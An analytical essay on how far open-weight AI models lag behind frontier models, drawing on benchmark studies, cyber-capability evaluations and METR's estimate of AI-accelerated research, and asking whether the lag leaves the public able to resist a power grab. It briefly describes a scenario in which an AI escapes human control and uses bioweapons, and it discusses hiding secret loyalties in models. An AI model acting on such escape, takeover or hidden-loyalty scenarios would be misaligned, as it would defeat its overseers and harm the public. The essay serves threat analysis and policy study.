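A defender can stop more attacks without a better model by adding a second barrier. If each barrier stops 95 per cent of the attacks that reach it, the two together stop 99.75 per cent, provided they fail for different reasons. That is better than a single barrier that stops 99 per cent.

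*Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (2025) adds speed to this kind of calculation. It assumes that attackers must get through several defences before anyone detects them. A small loss in defenders' relative speed is then as harmful as a huge increase in the number of attacks, though defenders can compensate by adding defences in proportion. They can also slow everything down, for example by limiting how fast data can leave a network or requiring a person to approve risky actions. A hospital can lock an account after five wrong passwords without using a frontier model.

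Like the Elo example, this calculation assumes that attempts are independent, but capable AI could help attackers learn faster from failure. If defenders use an open-weight model, the leader can also practise on a private copy, and a trick that works on the copy may work against everyone who relies on that model. Defenders can reduce this risk by using several unrelated models, along with barriers that contain no AI. They can also learn from failed attacks and, with good backups, may survive a successful one.

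### Where preparation can make up for a weaker model

Preparation probably helps most against hacking, because defenders can examine their own software before anyone attacks it. They can also share the work, since one organisation's patch protects everyone who installs it. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, is more optimistic about this than most experts. In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), he accepts that an attacker with exclusive access to a superintelligent bug finder would find many bugs in the short term. But he expects that if such tools were openly available, developers would eventually use them to remove bugs before releasing their software.

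*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020) describes the legal scholar Peter Swire's argument that publishing software code helps defenders more than hackers, because flaws are hard to keep secret anyway and programmers repair the ones they learn about. An army has less reason to publish the location of its landmines, because outsiders have little to teach it. Open-weight models can help with repairs, but if they arrive months late, the leader has had months to collect flaws that only its newer models can find.

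Persuasion is harder to prepare for, because no one-time fix can protect people from it. Buterin proposes giving people AI that runs on their own devices, is loyal to them, and warns them about manipulation. A superintelligent persuader would then face a person with a slightly less capable adviser. He admits that getting everyone to use such a tool quickly would be very difficult, but thinks it might be enough to reach politicians, civil servants and others who make important decisions. He also wants people to get their information from more varied sources, so that nobody can mislead them all at once.

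Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, doubted that such defensive tools would arrive in time. He asked why nobody had already built an AI to talk people out of the delusions that chatbots had encouraged. The obstacle was not obviously a lack of capability, so people may have a good enough model and still not build the defence.

A side with inferior autonomous weapons can partly make up for it by having more of them, but someone has to manufacture the extra weapons beforehand. Garfinkel and Dafoe think defensive drones might eventually fill the air around a target, since they can hover, coordinate and fight several attackers in turn. They call this plausible but far from certain, and even if it works, this kind of defence favours whichever side has the most factories.

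A government can carry out surveillance without having the best AI. Once a model can transcribe phone calls and pick out the names of dissidents, the government can monitor more people by running more copies. An open-weight model might be good enough for that, so its release could help the police as much as the people they are watching. A better model would still help to connect scattered clues. Citizens' best protection may be encryption, which is easy to use and can be extremely hard to break. The government could instead hack into their phones and read messages before they are encrypted, so citizens would also need to defend their phones against hacking.

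### Buterin's case for defensive technology

Buterin set out his broader argument in "My techno-optimism", an essay that Fortune (2023) described as a response to a manifesto by the investor Marc Andreessen. He argues for speeding up technologies that protect people more than they help attackers, and avoiding those that give more power to a central authority. He calls this d/acc, short for decentralised and democratic, differential defensive acceleration.

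Buterin (2025) argues in *d/acc* that democratic and decentralised societies do best when defence is easy. When it is hard, he expects conflict until the strongest side takes over. He objects to giving a trusted authority enough power to stop every threat, as some people would prefer, because the authority may itself become the threat. He therefore wants defences that work without "the good guys (or good AIs)" being in charge.

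Buterin gave an example in his reply to *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others. In one of its endings, an AI system that has escaped human control kills almost everyone with biological weapons. Buterin suggested that better ventilation and air cleaning could cut the spread of airborne disease by a factor of four, rapid testing by three, and a simple boost to the immune system by 1.5. Together they would cut it by a factor of 18, which he thought would be enough to stop even measles from spreading. Like the calculation with two barriers, this assumes that each measure works as well alongside the others as it does alone.

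None of these measures requires the defenders to have the best AI when the attack comes. Buterin argued that if the strongest AI could cover fields and forests with factories by 2030, the second-strongest could put filters and sensors in buildings. The defences wouldn't have to be perfect, because an attacker that already held a powerful position might not risk it on a plan with a high chance of partly failing.

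Others share Amodei's worry about biology. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study suggesting that attackers currently have the advantage there and that AI may increase that advantage. Pilz and colleagues warn that even defenders with a very capable model may not find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a somewhat weaker model.

Kokotajlo (2025), the lead author of the scenario, made the most serious objection to Buterin in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*. He agreed that a friendly rival AI could in principle prepare against any particular attack, but he expected progress to be so fast by then that a six-month lead would probably be too big for the defenders to overcome. The stronger AI could think of a strategy they had missed, or sabotage their preparations. The leading company might also have already bought all its rivals or driven them out of business. Kokotajlo said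 he would be more optimistic if several companies stayed within three months of the frontier.

He also argued that a country could survive a cyberattack and still lose a war. France, for example, might protect its power grid from a superintelligent hacker but lose to an enormous army of robots.

Tom Davidson of Forethought replied that six months seemed fine, because building large-scale physical infrastructure takes years. This is a good answer for air filters, provided people have already started installing them and the leader does not control the supply. It is less convincing for hacking or strategy, where the leader can use a new model as soon as it is ready. It also doesn't answer Kokotajlo's point about the robot army, since air filters don't protect against a military attack of that kind.

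Buterin wrote that defence becomes unrealistic when "one actor gets very far ahead" and nobody else even partly keeps up, which is why he wants AI to spread. Kokotajlo agreed with him that hostility to open-source AI becomes riskier if the leader can't be trusted. Buterin also took seriously the criticism that superintelligence might arrive before the defences do. If liability laws were not enough, he would support a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two, to give people more time to prepare.

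### When the public has to attack

Technology that favours defence can help the public resist a power grab. But once a ruler has seized power, the public has to take it back, and the same technology can make that harder. Secure networks keep out the opposition's hackers, for example, and defensive drones protect the presidential palace.

The Course Correct, a blog that criticises simple versions of defensive acceleration, gives the example of two imaginary countries. If the first attacked the second, it would have to spend three times as much as the second needed for defence. If the second attacked the first, it would need only a sixth of what the first spent on defence. Each pair of opponents therefore has two balances between attack and defence, one for each direction of attack, and improving one may not improve the other. Technology that helps a defender in one conflict can also help an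 attacker in another. In another of the blog's examples, a country's new border walls make it safer for a neighbour to use biological weapons, since the disease is less likely to spread back.

Who attacks and who defends also changes from task to task within a single power grab. A company that tries to break into military networks is the attacker, and the government is the defender. A president who already commands the army may be trying to keep illegal orders secret, and then the journalists trying to expose them are the attackers. If officials suppress 95 per cent of leaks and twenty people independently try to publish the orders, there is a 64 per cent chance that at least one succeeds. But publishing the orders does not remove the president from office. That may take large numbers of people acting together, and a government with good surveillance can arrest them in small groups before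 they do.

Some defences are less likely than others to strengthen a usurper. An air filter or an encrypted phone protects its owner, whoever is in power. But a secure military command network protects whoever gives the orders, so making it harder to hack helps only while the right people control it.

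## Measurements of how far open-weight models trail

How much preparation the public needs depends partly on how far its models trail the leader's. Researchers usually express this gap as a lag, which is the time since a closed model first scored at least as high as the open model on the same test.

For example, the Chinese company Moonshot released the weights of its Kimi K3.1 Pro model on 4 November 2026. According to Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), Anthropic's closed model Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same level 64 days earlier. Nobody had released a better open-weight model by 3 December, so the lag had grown to 93 days.

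The measured lag depends on whether researchers measure it only on release days or average it over all days. Suppose each new open-weight model arrives 64 days behind the frontier, and a new one comes out every 90 days. The lag grows from 64 days to 154 before the next release brings it back down, so it averages 109 days. Measuring only on release days would give 64.

The lag also doesn't measure how much better the leader's model is today. On 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337 on the index Raschka used, and the best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. This 31-point gap matters more than the lag in a contest, but less for a threshold task.

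### General capability

The index in these examples combines many benchmarks, which are standard tests for AI models, on a scale that allows comparisons over several years. Raschka used it to date open-weight releases from May 2024 onwards. Several flagship models were about two to six months behind at release. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind in July 2024, DeepSeek-R1 130 days in January 2025, and Kimi K3 95 days in mid-2026. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 175 days behind on 1 December 2026.

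Epoch AI instead averages the lag over every day in a period, using its own combination of benchmarks, the Epoch Capabilities Index. From January 2023 to October 2025, the average lag was three months and the average gap was about 7 points. From January to late May 2026, the average lag was four months and the average gap was 8 points. Eight points is about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, and GPT-5.5, from April 2026.

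The four-month figure depends on how Epoch AI handles uncertainty. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from April 2026, scored 151.6, but its confidence interval ran from about 148 to 159. Epoch therefore drew many random samples from its benchmark results and recalculated every model's score from each sample. It counted an open model as having caught up with an earlier closed one if the open model scored higher in at least 5 per cent of the samples. This rule is lenient because the closed model could score higher in the other 95 per cent. When Epoch instead required the open model's main score to be higher, the average lag rose to six months.

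According to Epoch AI, the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, the 8-point gap also implies a longer lag, of about seven months. So four months is at the low end of what Epoch's own data support.

Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) uses the length of tasks that models can do to estimate how far open-weight models trail. Its data comes from METR, an independent evaluator, which records how long human experts need for each task and finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. That length was about 12 hours for the closed model Opus 4.6, released in February 2026.

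If the closed frontier's task length doubles every *T* months and is *r* times that of the best open model, then

lag = T × log₂(r)

With a doubling time of 5.5 months and a ratio of 1.74, whose base-2 logarithm is about 0.8, the lag is 5.5 × 0.8, or 4.4 months. This agrees well with Epoch's headline figure, but METR has tested few open models. In the spring of 2026, a commenter on the forum LessWrong noted that the last Chinese model METR had evaluated dated from November 2025.

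### Why private tests show a longer lag

The longest estimates come from benchmarks whose questions are kept private. *How far behind are open models*, a 2026 study posted on LessWrong, used eight private benchmarks and nine public ones. It measured the time from when a closed model first passed a given score to when an open model did. It usually measured this at every 5 percentage points, which gave about 110 measurements. Open models were roughly four to six months behind on the public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on the private ones.

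Some of the high figures result from the method. An open model that improves on its predecessors by a large margin can pass several scores at once, even though frontier models reached those scores at different times. The lags measured for the earliest scores can then overstate how far the model trails. For example, Kimi K2.5 produced one measurement of about ten months, although it was less than ten months behind the frontier. But the researchers used the same method for public and private tests, so this doesn't explain why the lag on private tests was nearly twice as long.

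A more likely reason is that developers can prepare for public tests. They may fail to remove the questions from their training data, or deliberately train on very similar tasks. Closed developers do this too, but Lambert (2026), in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, presumes that the leading Chinese developers concentrate slightly more on benchmarks because they want to be seen keeping up. These developers can also buy training environments cheaply after the leading American companies have paid a great deal for them. Lambert still considers the Chinese models strong and thinks it would be naive to attribute their results to test preparation alone.

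Poor hosting could also lengthen the measured lag on private tests. Testers often run open models through other companies' services to keep their questions from the Chinese developers, but these companies sometimes make mistakes that reduce the models' performance. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) avoided this problem when it tested GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. CAISI ran the weights on its own cloud servers and checked that it could reproduce two of Z.ai's published results.

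CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) still found a much wider gap on a private software test than on a public one:

| Test | Questions | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting programs in another language (PortBench) | Private | 42% | 61% | 78% | 80% |
| Fixing reported faults in software (SWE-Bench Verified) | Public | 75% | 87% | 81% | 90% |
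| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | Public | 91% | 91% | 96% | 93% |
| Advanced school mathematics (OTIS AIME) | Public | 99% | 97% | 100% | 100% |

GLM-5.2 trailed GPT-5.5 by 36 percentage points on the private software test and by 6 on the public one. Preparation for the public test may not explain the whole difference between these gaps, since the two tests involve different work, but bad hosting can't explain it. The nearly equal mathematics scores mean little, because a test can't show which model is better when both score almost 100 per cent.

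Z.ai placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between those of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but CAISI found it significantly below that of the older Opus 4.6 on its own private test. Across all its tests, CAISI judged GLM-5.2 to be about as capable as GPT-5.2. GPT-5.2 came out in December 2025 and GLM-5.2 in June 2026, a lag of six months.

Some private tests may exaggerate the lag. OpenAI had access to material from FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, and testers have sent questions from the ARC-AGI reasoning tests to closed developers' services. Either could have raised closed models' scores. But the LessWrong researchers suspect the lag on real work is even longer, because the closed companies learn from many more business customers.

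A small test by Epoch supports that suspicion. Epoch gave six models 11 tasks from its own staff's work, with about as much context as a new employee would get. The best closed models did well at coding and data analysis but fell short on tasks that needed broader judgement. Open-weight models struggled even with the well-defined tasks, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that open models trailed by about seven months in another unusual test, which asked models to reason about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture.

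Someone resisting a power grab will rarely face a problem that resembles a public test question, so the figures from private tests are probably the better guide, even if eight to ten months is somewhat too high.

### Hacking

Governments have paid particular attention to hacking, partly because the lag gives defenders time to repair software before attackers can download a model that finds the same flaws. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested models' hacking abilities since 2023. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

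The lower figure comes from 70 narrow tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a code. A data analyst with little knowledge of security could do some of them, while others need an expert with ten years' experience. AISI gave each model five attempts at each task. At every level of difficulty, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were released four months earlier. DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, released five months before it.

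The higher figure comes from long simulated attacks. One requires a model to complete 32 steps to get through a company network of about 20 computers, which AISI estimates would take a human expert around 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to the eleventh step and then stalled. It got about as far as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not the best closed model at hacking when it came out.

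An intruder in a real network has to complete a whole attack, so the long simulations resemble a power grab more closely. But AISI considers them weaker evidence because it has fewer of them. It also can't tell whether a model stalls because a step is too hard or because the model loses track of a long plan. The simulated networks had no active defenders, so the results give little evidence of how well GLM-5.2 would do against people trying to keep it out.

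The open models were cheaper to run. A full run of the simulation cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. A group with little money could therefore afford more attempts with an open model, and many more with V4-Pro.

CAISI also judged GLM-5.2 to be about as good at hacking as Opus 4.6, which implies a lag of four months. But closed models had improved sharply in those months, so even a four-month lag left a large gap on one of CAISI's tests. The test gives a model a known flaw in the Chrome browser's code and measures how much control over the program it can gain. GLM-5.2 achieved 21 per cent of the possible results, compared with 41 per cent for GPT-5.5, which was already on general sale, and 57 per cent for Mythos Preview.

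Z.ai narrowed this gap with its next model, GLM-5.3. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026) used a version of Epoch's index based on hacking tests. GLM-5.3 scored 160, between GPT-5.4 (157, released in March) and GPT-5.5 (162, released in April). The best closed models had reached 171. Mantell and Stewart warn that some of these scores come from only a few tests.

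Epoch and AISI measured the lag differently, so Epoch's estimate of six to seven months does not necessarily mean that open-weight models have fallen further behind since AISI estimated four to seven. AISI compared release dates, whereas Epoch counted back from October, more than a month after Z.ai released GLM-5.3's weights.

How far GLM-5.3 trails also depends on the skill tested. It scored 84.5 per cent on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, ahead of the closed models Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). It trailed both models on the harder task of turning flaws into working attacks.

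Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview in April because it could build sophisticated attacks from start to finish without human help. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, published in September, five Anthropic researchers (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) concluded that GLM-5.3 also had strong abilities of this kind. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has warned about open-weight models, but Nathan Lambert, who thinks some of those warnings are exaggerated, agrees about the capability. He wrote in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026) that GLM-5.3 had crossed the threshold that Mythos Preview set. GLM-5.3 still scored 5 points below Mythos Preview on Epoch's index, so the public could have gained the ability to build such attacks but remain worse at it than people with access to Mythos Preview.

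### A forecast that the lag would disappear

In June 2026, Dborin (2026), in *Prediction*, extrapolated the lag on a popular index of general capability from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. The lag had been shrinking since the summer of 2024, and the trend line reached zero on 3 December 2026. On that date, the best open-weight model was still 93 days behind on the index that Raschka used, which also comes from Artificial Analysis.

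Dborin had expected the line to be misleading. He repeated the calculation for 18 benchmarks and found that the average lag was almost flat, at just under five months. Open models had gone from 15 months behind in coding to one or two, but had slipped somewhat further behind on most other tests. The shrinking lag on the main index came largely from progress in coding.

In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) give a more optimistic account. They divide recent AI history into three eras, each beginning with a major advance by a closed developer, and measure how long open models take to match the era's first leading model. That time roughly halved with each new era. An open model took 8.5 months to match OpenAI's o1-preview, the first widely used model trained to reason at length. In the current era of models that carry out long tasks by themselves, Kimi K2.6 took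 4.8 months to pass Opus 4.5, and GLM-5.2 took six months to pass GPT-5.2.

However, open models can match the first model of each era sooner than before and still be just as far behind the newest one. Cloutier and colleagues also found that Kimi K3 scored higher than Fable 5 on their chosen tests, but they kept using Fable 5 for their daily work.

The evidence on whether open models are catching up is mixed. AISI found that they were catching up in hacking. In the LessWrong study, the lag was shortest around January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, and has grown since on both public and private tests. Mozilla found that the length of tasks open models can do was doubling every 3.9 months, compared with every 5.5 months for closed models. If both rates continued, open models would draw level in about 11 months, in the summer of 2027. But this projection extends past trends forward, as did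 the line that reached zero on 3 December.

### Adding the head start inside the companies

All these studies compare open models with closed models that outsiders could use or test, so they leave out the leader's head start with unreleased models. The lag behind the internal frontier is

lag behind public models + time the leader had the capability before releasing it

Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind on 3 December because Anthropic had released a model of the same level, Fable 5.1, on 1 September. If Anthropic had already had that capability for 42 days, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 135 days behind the company's internal models. How long Anthropic really had it is not public, but earlier models suggest a range:

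| Assumed delay before release | Where the figure comes from | Total lag |
|---|---|---|
| 42 days | The shortest time for which Anthropic can have used Mythos Preview before announcing it | 135 days (4.4 months) |
| 114 days | An estimate of the time from the end of Mythos's training to the release of Fable 5 | 207 days (6.8 months) |
| 218 days | The time from the end of GPT-4's training to its release | 311 days (10.2 months) |

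The last two delays come from Cloutier and colleagues, who assumed that Anthropic finished training Mythos in mid-February 2026. The end of training is only a rough guide to when a company can use a model, because staff may try unfinished versions earlier or need several more weeks to make the finished one useful.

Adding a delay of 114 days to the private-test estimate of eight to ten months would give a total of about a year, while adding it to Epoch's estimate of four months would give just under eight months. The uncertainty about the public lag therefore matters about as much as the uncertainty about the delay.

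These delays come from companies that wanted to sell their models. A leader preparing to seize power might keep its best model secret for much longer, or release a version without the skills that mattered most. Its head start would then keep growing, and measurements of public models would not show it.

### Skills that nobody has compared

Most of the tests behind these estimates cover coding, mathematics, science questions and hacking. AISI warns that its results for hacking don't show how far open models trail at anything else. There are no published estimates of the lag for several skills that could decide a power grab:

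- persuading voters, soldiers or officials
- planning a political or military campaign
- designing weapons or controlling swarms of drones
- hiding a secret loyalty in a model, or finding one

The evidence for AI research is only partial, because coding tests cover some of the work but choosing experiments and interpreting results are harder to score. When Epoch tested models on its own staff's tasks, even the best closed models fell short at designing informative experiments.

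Games give a rough idea of how much a lag might matter for strategy. Epoch had models play *Slay the Spire*, a card game that requires long-term planning. Mantell and Stewart report that in six months, the best models went from struggling to win at all to winning over 90 per cent of games at the easiest setting. If two sides had competed to finish the game, the one with a model six months behind the frontier could have gone from near-equality to near-certain defeat. Politics has no fixed rules or repeated practice games, so progress there may be slower.

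The evidence is somewhat better for the routine work of resistance. Mozilla reports that Fable 5 led Kimi K3 by 92 Elo points in a comparison of professional tasks such as writing reports. Under the Elo formula used in chess, Kimi K3's work would win 37 per cent of direct comparisons. This gap would matter more in a trial than in a petition or a press release.

Searching a large leak of documents could be harder for open models. Testers hid several facts in texts of about a million tokens (the word fragments that models read) and asked models to find them. Google's closed Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded 89 per cent of the time, while DeepSeek's open V4-Pro succeeded 41 per cent of the time. Journalists could split the documents into smaller batches, but they might then miss a connection between an email in one batch and a payment in another.

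Persuasion is difficult to measure because the experiments require human subjects, and researchers would have to repeat them for each important release. Governments will probably keep tests of weapons design secret. Secret loyalties may be easier to study, since one team could use a closed model to hide a loyalty and another could use an open model to search for it.

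## What a lag of months is worth when AI speeds up AI research

The gap in capability between two models is the progress the leader made during the lag. A model four months behind is nearly as good as the best one if the frontier improves slowly, but the same lag could leave the public losing most contests with the leader if it improves quickly. Today's lag is a poor guide to the future gap if AI progress is speeding up, and there is now evidence that it is, at least at one company.

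### A feedback loop

AI companies use their own models to write code, run experiments and analyse the results. This helps their researchers find better ways to train models, and the next model is better at helping them. A company that keeps its best model in-house gets this help before anyone else.

The loop won't necessarily keep accelerating progress, because researchers make the easy discoveries first and each further improvement takes more work. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson of Forethought weighed these two effects in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They use "software intelligence explosion" to mean extremely fast progress that comes from better algorithms alone, without extra chips. The outcome depends on *r*, the number of times software quality doubles when cumulative research effort doubles.

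Suppose AI does all the research, so that software twice as good does research twice as fast. The next doubling of quality then takes 2^(1/*r*) times as much effort as the last one, but the AI works at twice the speed. The time it takes changes by a factor of

2^(1/r − 1)

If the first doubling takes six months, the next two take:

| *r* | Second doubling | Third doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12 months | 24 months |
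| 1 | 6 months | 6 months |
| 2 | 4.2 months | 3 months |

When *r* is above 1, progress keeps accelerating until something else limits it, and when *r* is below 1, the acceleration fades. Eth and Davidson thought the evidence on past research suggested that the loop could overcome diminishing returns. In a later paper, Davidson and Tom Houlden gave a probability of about 60 per cent that, once AI could do all AI research, more than three years of progress would take less than one year. They gave about 20 per cent for more than ten years of progress. At three times the old pace, a four-month lag would leave a follower as far behind in capability as a year's lag did before.

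### When a steady lag hides a growing gap

Suppose the leader starts 8 points ahead on a capability index and both sides gain 2 points a month, so the follower is four months behind. Epoch AI measured a similar lag and gap in early 2026, although the frontier was rising by only a little over 1 point a month. Then suppose the leader doubles its pace to 4 points a month while the follower stays at 2.

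| Months since the leader sped up | Leader | Follower | Gap | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 0 | 8 points | 4 months |
| 4 | 24 | 8 | 16 points | 4 months |
| 6 | 32 | 12 | 20 points | 5 months |
| 12 | 56 | 24 | 32 points | 8 months |

For the first four months the lag doesn't change, because the follower is still catching up with models that the leader built before it sped up. The gap doubles in that time. After six months the gap is 20 points, two and a half times its original size, but the lag has grown by only a month. People who watched only the lag would notice the acceleration late and underestimate it.

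If the follower also doubles its pace after six months, the gap stays at 20 points and the lag stays at five months. The follower would have to improve faster than the leader to close the gap.

The follower might speed up sooner, for instance once its model is as good as the leader's was when the leader began to accelerate. That happens after four months. The lag then never exceeds four months, but the gap settles at 16 points instead of 8. If the leader kept doubling its pace every four months and the follower always did the same four months later, the gap would reach 64 points within a year while the lag stayed at four months.

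Acceleration still helps the follower with threshold tasks. The follower can do a task that requires 24 points after twelve months at the old pace, or after eight months if it speeds up after the fourth. The public could become able to do more and more of the routine work of resistance while its chances in contests get worse.

### METR's estimate at Anthropic

The best evidence that a leading company has sped up is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR spent eleven weeks on the study, from August to October, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of the findings, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use.

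METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true multiple were nearer 1.3 or 3. The main published evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave multiples from 1.1 to 2.9.

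When METR included models from every developer, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggested that the difference may have arisen because the index understated Anthropic's earlier progress, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. If Anthropic really has accelerated more than the others, its lead is growing, which would make it harder for rivals to restrain it.

METR guessed that AI caused about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, though it thought factors other than AI had probably contributed in late 2025. AI could not yet make major contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, but researchers had seen "signs of life".

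Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the report, and METR wrote that the company removed more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid releasing information that could accelerate other developers. Withholding that information protects its lead over dangerous followers as well as harmless ones, but the public must then take METR's word for how fast the lead is growing.

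The change of pace would have been easy to miss from public models alone. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at released models could argue that Mythos was a single jump and not part of a lasting change. Data from further internal models raised an earlier estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

On 3 December, the best open-weight model was 93 days behind a public Anthropic model. If Anthropic is improving 1.9 times as fast as before, 93 days of progress now equals about 177 days, or nearly six months, at the old rate. If the speedup is 1.4 times, the figure for all developers, it equals about 130 days.

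The size of the lag suggests that the developers of open-weight models have sped up too. In the example, a follower that kept its old pace for a year ended up eight months behind. Anthropic's acceleration began over a year ago, but the lag on public benchmarks is about three months. The conclusion is less certain because the lags on private tests are longer and part of the leader's progress may still be hidden inside the company.

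### Anthropic's own threshold

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for accelerated AI research. A single model meets it if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The company also meets it if it observes or expects a doubling in its pace of progress, provided that automation plausibly explains a substantial part of the increase and the trend seems likely to accelerate further.

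On 10 November, Anthropic stated in an amended filing for its stock market listing that it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. It did not rely on what it had observed from current models. Zinner (2026) notes in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that the filing does not specify which future models Anthropic means or how much acceleration it expects from them.

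The threshold may have been close for months. In August, Anthropic reported an acceleration of less than a factor of 2. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the company's own figures in the private version of that report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that these models had already crossed the threshold. According to Zinner, most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that they had not.

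Anthropic also admitted in its filings that it had previously recognized a significant acceleration only afterwards. Benchmarks measure finished models, so they show faster research only after it has produced results. If the leading company can be late to notice its own acceleration, courts and legislators who depend on public releases will notice it even later.

The filing also warned that Anthropic "may lose visibility across certain processes" as Claude takes over more of its work. The company plans to record critical development activity and have AI search the records for worrying behaviour by human and AI insiders. This could catch an employee trying to build a secret loyalty into a model, but it offers less protection against executives who control the monitoring.

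### How far computing power limits the loop

Doubling the overall pace of progress requires much more than twice as much research work. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much more. She works at METR but had no part in its study. Her estimate goes as follows:

1. A model's capability depends on the computing power used to train it multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. AI researchers speed up only the algorithms, so these have to improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 because the acceleration itself is uncertain.
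2. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two are equally important, the speed of discovery is the square root of labour times computing power.
3. With the same computing power for experiments, labour therefore has to rise by the square of 2 to 3, or 4 to 9 times.
4. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. To sustain the new pace after several months, the increase may have to be about tenfold.

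Anthropic's staff informally report about a twelvefold increase. Cotra compares the effect to a bubble in which researchers live through ten days for every day outside. Her naive extrapolation, in which the acceleration keeps compounding, reaches superintelligence within a year.

The formula in the second step also shows why the loop might slow down. If labour rose a hundredfold and computing power for experiments stayed the same, discovery would speed up only tenfold. The limit is much tighter if labour can't substitute for other inputs at all. If AI did half of a research project instantly but couldn't speed up the rest, the project would still take half as long as before. Thomas Kwa reasons similarly that if other work were a strict bottleneck, faster coding could raise Anthropic's total output of code only up to a fixed limit. Some of his colleagues at METR disagree with his assumptions.

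*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But Anthropic redacted the bottleneck analysis, so outsiders can't judge how thorough it was.

A shortage of computing power would help the public only if it slowed the leader more than the followers. In the example, if the leader ran short after six months and fell back to 2 points a month just as the follower doubled its pace to 4, the follower would close the 20-point gap in ten months. If both ran short, the gap would remain, and developers of open-weight models usually have fewer chips to begin with.

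In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd describes another loop, in which better models bring in revenue that pays for more computing power, which produces better models. The frontier companies' combined revenue grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing eightfold a year when he wrote in 2026. He also mentions that fierce competition from open models pushes prices down. Open-weight models could therefore slow the leader by reducing its income, even if they never matched its best system.

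### Forecasts of a decisive lead

Kokotajlo's scenario *AI 2027* shows what a strong feedback loop might do for a fictional American company, OpenBrain. By January 2027, OpenBrain's newest model has tripled the speed at which the company improves its algorithms, up from a doubling with the previous model. By September, its AI systems make a year's worth of such progress every week. A company six months behind at that point would face a far larger lead than any measured today.

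Mowshowitz judges from METR's finding that the research speed-up is so far several months ahead of the *AI 2027* timeline. Cotra's figures roughly support this, since an overall doubling by October 2026 would mean algorithms were improving 2 to 3 times as fast. Ryan Greenblatt, by contrast, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. None of this confirms the later part of the scenario, which requires the loop to keep strengthening for another year.

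Kokotajlo has also argued that a lead can be decisive without an intelligence explosion. His 2019 post *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* assumes that AI will transform the world as the Industrial Revolution did, but 10 to 100 times as fast. At those speeds, a 30-year lead shrinks to between about four months and three years. If an army could have conquered opponents whose weapons were 30 years behind its own, a company with a few months' lead in AI might one day be able to do the same.

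He later judged one of the post's key arguments flawed. Any argument of this type has a problem: leads may get shorter when everyone speeds up. If AI lets the leader do ten years of work in one, it may also let the followers copy in a month what used to take them almost a year. The gap grows only if copying speeds up less than invention does.

Francis (2026), the head of a company that sells AI to police forces, applies the argument to countries. He thinks the first country with self-improving AI might gain a permanent advantage, whereas the advantages from atomic weapons and stealth technology eroded quickly. Part of his reasoning is that the country could use hacking to disrupt other countries' attempts to train models. This is speculation, but it shows how a leader could widen the gap by slowing its followers down.

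### "So long that it means irrelevance"

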